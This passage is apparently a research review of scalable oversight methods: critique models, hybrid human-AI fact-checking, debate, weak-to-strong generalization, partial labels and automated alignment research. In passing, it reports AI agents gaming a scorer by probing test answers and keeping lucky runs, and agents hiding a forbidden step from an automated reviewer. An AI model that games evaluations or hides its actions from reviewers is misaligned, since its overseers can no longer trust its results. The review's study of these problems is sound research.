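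People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but they didn't catch more bugs than it did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out its mistakes.

Critiques didn't significantly help raters on difficult competition programming problems. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair, without running them. The team had generated many attempts at each problem to find a pair that was hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and usually couldn't spot the bug either.

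OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run code. In a test with GPT-5, this caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than showing the model only the proposed change. They also made the reviewer less talkative, since engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth

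P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if its chance of being right exceeds 21%. If the flaw is minor and catching it saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance and accept an oversensitive judge. This fits the evidence that wrongly rejecting good outputs usually does less damage than accepting bad ones.

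Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% when OpenAI's coding model Codex had written all the code. These rates only roughly indicate how often the comments were right, since an engineer may accept a wrong comment, and they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they probably share some errors. Trębacz's team warns that engineers may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

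### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In hybridization, people and a model rate separately, and a rule decides whose verdict to use for each output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict of the correctly formatted runs, and used the share of runs that agreed as the AI's confidence. Trained fact-checkers provided the gold labels.

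The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). People were therefore worse overall. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences adds

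(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This removed about an eighth of the AI's errors, at the cost of human ratings for only 15% of the sentences.

The method needs a model whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. It can't catch mistakes the model makes confidently, because no person sees those sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain on new sentences would probably be somewhat smaller.

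### Evidence without a verdict

Jain's team then gave raters different parts of the AI's output to see which parts helped on the sentences the AI was unsure about. The results below are for individual raters. The 45% is calculated from the other figures rather than reported directly.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
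| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters every form of help at once improved their accuracy most when the AI was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They saved raters some searching without telling them what to conclude. Search results without the quotations didn't help, so selecting the relevant passages seems to have made the difference. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't stop raters from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

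The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, experienced raters scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences without help. Showing them evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

This also affects the study's best result, 91.3% accuracy from combining the AI with raters who saw its evidence. Some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, while the comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round. When practised raters worked under both conditions, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it. Practice may therefore explain much of the apparent two-point gain.

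### A broader test with less success

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%.

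Shi's team tested the rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. One problem was that the models' stated confidence only moderately predicted their mistakes. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, where chance would be 50%. The fact-checker's confidence may have been more useful because it came from repeated searches for evidence on a single kind of task.

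Helping the raters directly had mixed effects too. In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on items that the model got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Raters also caught fewer unsafe plans, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, compared with 89.7% without help.

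Offering alternatives didn't stop raters from following the model. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the comparison between helped and unhelped raters to show cause and effect. On two of the datasets, the assistants also couldn't search the web.

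### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a rater or judge decides who is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. For example, if one debater says that SHA-256 is safe for passwords because nobody has broken it, the other can reply that a thief only needs to guess passwords quickly, not break SHA-256. The rater then only has to decide how fast a thief can guess. If debate works, training models to win also trains them to avoid claims that an opponent can refute.

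Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in every role. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story. The rater hadn't, and had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. A session went as follows:

1. The rater gives a starting probability for each answer.
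2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each may use 750 characters, up to 250 of them in verified quotations from the story.
3. The rater updates the probabilities and can ask questions.
4. The debaters reply in turn, and the rater either asks for another round or stops.

The rater's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the rater chose to continue. Raising p from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, enough to offset three more rounds. This is a proper scoring rule, unlike the payment scheme in Wen's programming trial, so it rewards raters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

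Raters chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancy sessions, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. The honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence caused 46% of the mistakes in debates, while the consultant obscuring the evidence caused 52% of those in consultancy. Raters should therefore become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy as debaters and consultants become more skilled.

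But Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. The comparison with human experts also has weaknesses, since only 19 people took part, six of them from the research team, and the consultancy sessions began months after the debates.

### Why the baseline matters

Making the consultant lie half the time can determine whether consultancy or debate scores higher. Suppose raters believe a truthful consultant 90% of the time and reject a lying one 58% of the time. These made-up rates average 74%, the same as in Michael's trial. If the consultant defended the right answer 90% of the time, raters would be right about 87% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 58%), and consultancy would beat debate's 84%. A developer who plans to train on the verdicts should still care more about how often raters reject a lying consultant,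 for the reason behind the agent score difference.

Direct answering, where the rater or judge sees only the question, is a different baseline, and it's easy to beat if the debaters have read something the rater hasn't. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models help weaker judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helps further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and there debate didn't consistently beat direct answering. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, debate beat consultancy in both these studies and in Michael's.

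The result against consultancy therefore holds up better than the result against direct answering. If a judge does well on its own and a misleading consultant lowers its accuracy, debate can beat consultancy just by lowering accuracy less.

A study can also separate the value of a debate from that of a single critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares judges in four conditions, each adding information: the problem alone, the problem with a proposed answer, those two plus a critic's opening statement, and the full debate. If most of the gain comes from the critic's opening, a developer can skip the later rounds.

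### Newer debate trials with people

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that both people and models judged claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. People reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate. But in the DeepMind fact-checking study, raters who saw two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below those without help. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the raters may have ignored the text because they had twice as much to read as in any other condition.

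Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to debate little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, but stayed roughly the same with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

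More than half of the 16-point gain could have come from guessing. Participants chose between two options, and the debate group started below chance, so accuracy would have risen to 50% if the debate had merely made them doubt their beliefs and guess. With about 100 people in each experiment, the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Weighted voting by groups gave a more encouraging result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The increase on related questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant, though Carro's team thought the benefit carried over to them.

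As judges, weaker models gained less consistently from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models started with much higher accuracy than the people, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall.

People's biases may also decide some debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a trial in which 369 people read a debate about who was the culprit in a story and chose which side to believe.

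### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate is supposed to work because the honest side can point to the flaw in a false argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest side can't do this because the dishonest debater has built an argument so long that neither side knows where the flaw is.

Suppose the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it isn't, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it's prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater picks a range to challenge, the dishonest one divides it again, and they continue until the range is small enough for the rater to check. The honest debater doesn't know the factors, so the final range will almost certainly not contain one. The rater then finds that the dishonest debater's claim about that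 range is true, and the dishonest debater wins.

In this case the honest debater could explain the quick test instead, but other questions may have no short explanation. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't help either, because many true claims need a long argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it's too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim. The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding the flaw. If an argument needs 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right, the argument has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being sound. To win, a dishonest prover would have to show that a particular estimate is too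 low, which it can't do if it has no better idea than the estimator where the flaw is.

This protection can also hurt an honest prover, who could end up with the same 37% after giving 1,000 true and necessary steps. The guarantee therefore requires the honest side to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change because of small errors in the estimates. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long proof that fails if any step fails may not be. It's unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

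A similar condition can remove the need for an honest debater. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation that relies on many small judgements and gives the same result even if, say, 1% of them are wrong. If a model reports a false result, more than 1% of its claimed judgements must be false, so checking 300 at random has a more than 95% chance of finding at least one false judgement. The supervisor restores a saved copy of the model before each question so that the model cannot adapt its answers to earlier checks. This works for tasks that someone can write as a formal computation, which excludes most conversations.

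Splitting an argument into small checks also gives a rater more chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically. Suppose the rater passes a false claim on 70% of checks, fails a true claim on 3% of checks, and rejects any claim that fails a check. With three checks, the rater accepts 34% of false claims and 91% of true ones. With ten, those figures fall to 3% and 74%. Smaller checks are worthwhile if they are easy enough to offset the extra chances for error.

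### Which help for which gap

The methods have worked on different tasks, and the gap between the rater and the AI was different in each case.

| Help | Task and raters | What the AI had that raters lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques, Saunders and colleagues | Summaries, paid raters | Mostly attention, since raters understood the task | Planted flaws found: 27% → 45% |
| Critiques, McAleese and colleagues | Short programs, experienced programmers | Thoroughness and knowledge of software libraries | More complete reviews than people alone, fewer invented bugs than the critic alone |
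| Hybridization, Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking, online raters | Better accuracy overall, but worse where it was unsure | 87.7% for the AI → 89.3% combined |
| Evidence only, Jain and colleagues | The uncertain sentences, less practised raters | Relevant quotations, though its verdicts were less accurate | 67.3% → 73.3% |
| Debate between people, Michael and colleagues | Story questions, raters who hadn't read the story | The text (human debaters stood in for the AI) | 84%, against 74% for consultancy |
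| Debate between models, Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology, non-experts | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3% → 57.6% |

A developer can match the help to the reason raters are wrong. Critiques suit raters who often overlook flaws they could recognise, especially in code, where they can check a critique by running the program. Hybridization needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, and raters who outperform it on those low-confidence cases. The developer can check for both using a small sample with gold labels. Showing evidence without a verdict is a sensible default for inexperienced fact-checkers.

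The evidence for debate is strongest when the debaters can quote a text that the rater hasn't read. The rater there lacks access more than ability, and can understand a quotation once a debater provides it. A rater of a research proof may read every line and still not understand the disputed step. The trials give little reason to think that a critique or a debate would be enough then.

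## Supervising harder cases with labels from easier ones

When people can't check an output even with help, developers can still train a model on cases that people can label and hope that what it learns carries over to the harder ones. Researchers test this by training a model on easy problems, or on a weak supervisor's labels, and then scoring it on hard problems whose known answers were withheld from training. Because the scoring requires known answers, all the evidence comes from problems that somebody could solve.

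### From easy problems to hard ones

In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a judge or a model on problems that people can grade, then use it on problems that they can't. According to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), Sun and colleagues (2024) trained judges on easier problems and used them to supervise models on harder ones, assuming that checking an answer is easier than producing one. GPT-4o's results on JudgeBench showed that this assumption isn't always safe.

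Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, ran a newer test in which the supervisor was also weak. It was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that solved only 4% of problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. The procedure had four steps:

1. The small model answers problems from MATH, an easier set with plenty of known answers.
2. A trust function, which is a small neural network, learns to predict whether each answer is right from the small model's internal activity as it finishes writing.
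3. The small model answers olympiad-level problems whose answer key the team sets aside. The trust function scores these answers, and the team keeps the ones with the highest scores.
4. A larger model, the student, trains on these problems by reinforcement learning, with the kept answers standing in for the key.

The table shows the students' accuracy on AIME.

| Student | Before training | Trained on a random selection of the small model's answers | Trained on its most trusted answers | Trained on correct answers |
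|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

Both students came within a point of their scores from training on correct answers, although about 31% of the trusted answers were wrong. But most of the improvement didn't require the trust function, since random selection gave the larger student 7.1 of its 7.7 points. The training may therefore mostly have made these models more reliable at things they could already do.

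The trust functions worked on new questions in a familiar format, but got worse when the team moved them to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Training a judge on school proofs and then using it to assess a research programme is a much bigger change than moving from competition problems to olympiad problems, which are harder but still the same kind of task.

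### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used small models in place of the people and large models in place of the more capable ones. The large models consistently did better than their supervisors, but worse than they would have if trained on correct labels.

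The likely explanation is that the student learned most of the skill in pre-training, its earlier training on huge amounts of text, and the weak labels mainly show it which task to do. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of versions of Pythia and OLMo models saved at different points in pre-training. Only the later versions beat their supervisors, and the change was fairly abrupt.

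The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

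A high PGR can be misleading because the student may have been far better than the supervisor before seeing any labels. In one of Uzunoğlu's tests, on general knowledge, a model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 13 billion.

| | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the possible training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 0 | – |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12% |
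| Trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 1 | 100% |

The PGR column is calculated from the accuracies. A student that learned almost nothing from its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measured improvement over the untrained student, as in the last column, which seems fairer. By that measure, choosing which weak labels to trust made a large difference here, unlike in the AIME test.

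A trained student can then supervise a larger one. On chess puzzles, a chain of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters produced a final model that solved 48.2%. The same large model solved 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly, and about 40% when it trained on an equal number of puzzles with the official solutions. The weak labels beat the official solutions partly because the trust function favoured easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students. Some "wrong" moves that it accepted were also as good as the official solution or better, according to a chess engine. But this trust function was trained on labelled puzzles of the same kind, so the chain doesn't show that supervision can extend from easy tasks to hard ones.

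### What AI researchers recovered, and how

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a student on weak labels. The student's task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

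The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to work out the test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Others trained many copies of a model with different random settings and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

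The agents' best method still worked when the team applied it to maths and coding, which is good evidence that it wasn't a trick. Another method worked on maths but failed on coding. The team also tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out what the larger model knew.

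### Errors that the student can learn

A weak supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its labels will be. Suppose two supervisors label solutions to fraction problems. Supervisor A is wrong on 20% of them at random. Supervisor B is wrong on only 10%, but always because it accepts any solution that crosses out matching digits, such as the 6s in 16/64. With enough examples, A's mistakes will mostly average out, but a student model trained on B's labels can learn B's pattern and may make all of B's mistakes.

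Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, mathematically analyzed students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a model in which only a simple final layer is trained. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The student does worse in the second only because it can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error there.

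More unlabelled data doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors give exactly the same labels and the student makes exactly the same predictions. The best mixture gives 5/8 of the weight to the first supervisor in one situation and to the second in the other. Only the correct answers differ, so no procedure that uses only the supervisors' labels can choose correctly in both. Comparing the supervisors also won't reveal a mistake they all share.

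A few gold labels can help a lot, because choosing the best mixture of five supervisors requires a developer to estimate at most four unknown quantities, no matter how complicated the student is. But the theory assumes that these labels come from the same kind of questions the student will face. If nobody can label those questions, the developer has to take gold labels from easier ones and assume that the supervisors make the same sort of mistakes on both.

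This is a serious problem for human supervision, because raters often share false beliefs. A language model's training data also includes a great deal of text by people with the same beliefs, so the model may learn human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Experiments with small models as supervisors could therefore overestimate how well human supervision works. In their theoretical analysis, Yao and colleagues found that the student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

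### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no expert can give the right answer to a question, but several can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient has no heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin's team showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The organisers pick one specialist at random for each question and ask whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A yes gives an ordinary gold label, while a no rules out one option. Because the choice of specialist is random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

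Now let A be the model's accuracy on the questions with a ruled-out option. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). The model therefore picks the ruled-out option at the rate

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four options and a rate of 8%, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%, and nobody needs to know the right answer to any of these questions to calculate it.

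Partial labels carry less information, so the organisers need more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, they need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) partial labels. In the example, 363 partial labels are as precise as 100 ordinary ones. With 300 questions, the estimate of 76% has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 5 for ordinary labels.

With many options, the estimates from partial labels can become nearly useless. In one of the team's tests, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller version of the dataset, ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 19% with a standard deviation of 7 points, while partial labels gave 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points. Partial labels worked better on medical exam questions, where they gave an estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. Combining both kinds of label usually gave a more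 precise estimate than either alone.

Yin and colleagues also used partial labels to guide a search for better ways to combine several model calls into one system. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But for each search the team tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, which favours their method somewhat.

No specialists took part in these tests. The team generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, so none of them were wrong. The formula is very sensitive to wrong ones. If 2% of the ruled-out options were actually the right answer, the estimate for a model with a true accuracy of 76% would drop to 72% with four options and 54% with sixteen, because the formula multiplies each mistake by K − 1. Specialists who often misjudge cases at the edge of their field could easily cause errors of this size.

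The method also needs a list of options that contains the right answer. That may be realistic for finding a software fault, where the engineers for each component can say the fault isn't in theirs. It is much less realistic for an essay or a research plan.

### Training on a model's own labels

A developer with no labels can try to draw out what the model has already learned. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a set of labels that were consistent with one another. They assumed that when labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, the model can easily predict each label from the others.

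Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each set of labels the score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

The method measures mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, computing the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. The constant α sets the weight of this sum.

For example, take two maths problems with two solutions each, where the solutions to each problem reach different answers, and set α to 1. If the labels follow correctness, the model might give each label a probability of 90%, for a score of 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Random labels at 50% each would score −2.77 even without contradictions. If every solution is marked "true", the model might give each label 99%, for a score of −0.04 before contradictions are counted. But two different answers to one problem can't both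 be right, so this labelling contains two contradictions, which lower its score to −2.04.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The developers then train the model on the finished labels.

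On tests of maths solutions and common misconceptions, the method worked about as well as training on gold labels. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, it beat training on labels from paid raters. Another test was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The method and training on gold labels both reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

The team also used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with gold labels.

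The method can only find concepts that the model already uses. To show this, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task suggested that the sun mattered. The method might have the same difficulty with a company's own rules for when a chatbot should refuse a request. It also worked better with a larger model. On the misconceptions test, it matched gold labels with a 70-billion-parameter model but fell moderately short with an 8-billion-parameter one.

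Later results were less encouraging. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that none of the methods they tuned by hand, including a simpler form of unsupervised elicitation, exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. They built their datasets to be hard to solve by memory or shortcuts, which may explain some of the difference. But their student had only 4 billion parameters, so this isn't a fair test of unsupervised elicitation with a large model.

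A deeper worry about using coherence as a stand-in for truth is that labels recording what most educated people believe would also be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions. The good result on common misconceptions suggests that a model can tell truth from common belief when its training data includes corrections, but there are no corrections to learn from where everyone is wrong.

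### Research that nobody can grade

Some of the hardest outputs to judge are in AI safety research. Developers hope AI agents will do much of the work of checking that the next generation of models is safe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

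Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Agents trained on these flawed judgements learn to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Developers also can't wait to see whether the judgements were right, because that could mean releasing a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly argues that researchers learn quickly when they can try something and observe the result, but that in safety research the most direct tests are often the most dangerous.

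Combining results can go wrong even when each study is sound. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a one in twenty chance that it's false and makes every study fail, then the chance that all ten miss it is at least that high. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

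Training agents on easier tasks doesn't clearly avoid this problem. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then design good new ones, but someone would still have to judge the new tests to find out whether it does. Uzunoğlu's team could confirm that their method carried over to AIME because AIME has an answer key.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that in hard-to-check areas, AI outputs seem to be improving faster in appearance than in quality. Asking a second copy of the AI to review the work helps only up to a point. This is an impression from working with the models, and a measurement would be more convincing.

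### Reasons for more optimism

*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives reasons for more hope about experimental work, which makes up much of safety research. This work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because often people can only think about it. But automated experiments could help test and improve the AI systems that do conceptual work.

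There is now good evidence that agents can do the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception, each with several benchmarks. The agents found training methods that reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers also proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best, though the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

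These results don't answer the Institute's argument, because Chen's team chose problems where benchmarks could show whether a method worked. They name scalable oversight as an example of the harder kind of problem. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by hiding a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Some of this cheating would have been harder to spot without fixed rules and benchmarks.

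The forum post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* summarises the Institute's paper. One commenter objected that the main problem with automated research is that it will help much less than its volume suggests, not that people will trust it too much. The commenter expected people to know that AI-written research contains mistakes and to trust it less, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones.

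It's a reasonable prediction for careful researchers, but people don't always discount AI output by the right amount. On average, Recchia's participants grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. A discount also has to allow for shared mistakes. Someone who halves the weight of each of the ten safety studies but still treats them as independent will be far too confident.

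Another commenter, who tests robots and similar machines, argued that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests covered and keep looking for ones they missed. This lets them count part of what would otherwise be a vague judgement about safety. The commenter accepted that this approach wouldn't show whether a test was relevant, or help with a system that behaves differently when someone is measuring it.

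A third commenter thought the paper was, if anything, too optimistic, because it said little about how researchers choose the problem. Before 2008, analysts priced packages of mortgages with sound mathematics but estimated the risks from years in which house prices only rose, so checking each calculation more carefully wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

### Auditing whether people still understand the work

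Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding of the work instead of checking the output. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defense. Someone in the group must understand each key part, but no one person has to understand everything.

The group needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but only a good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis. It doesn't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. If the group fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, until the group fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything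 and have to withdraw affected releases.

Evidence supports the worry behind the proposal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin's team found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while review comments per line had fallen. They also cite experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well. They expect audits to help even before anyone fails one, because people check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for it.

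Auditors would see only a sample of projects. If 10% of a company's projects are understood by nobody, 20 randomly chosen audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. At 1%, the chance is 18%. Audits are therefore better at detecting a general decline in understanding than at finding one dangerous exception. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing the most important projects.

People can also understand a piece of work without knowing whether it is correct. The First Proof referees understood the matroid proof but couldn't settle its doubtful step. A research group could explain every experiment perfectly and pass its audit while relying on the same false assumption as the agents that ran the experiments, and the auditors might share that assumption. An audit can show a developer that somebody is in a position to notice a mistake, which is useful when otherwise nobody would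 have read the work, but it doesn't provide a gold label for the conclusion.
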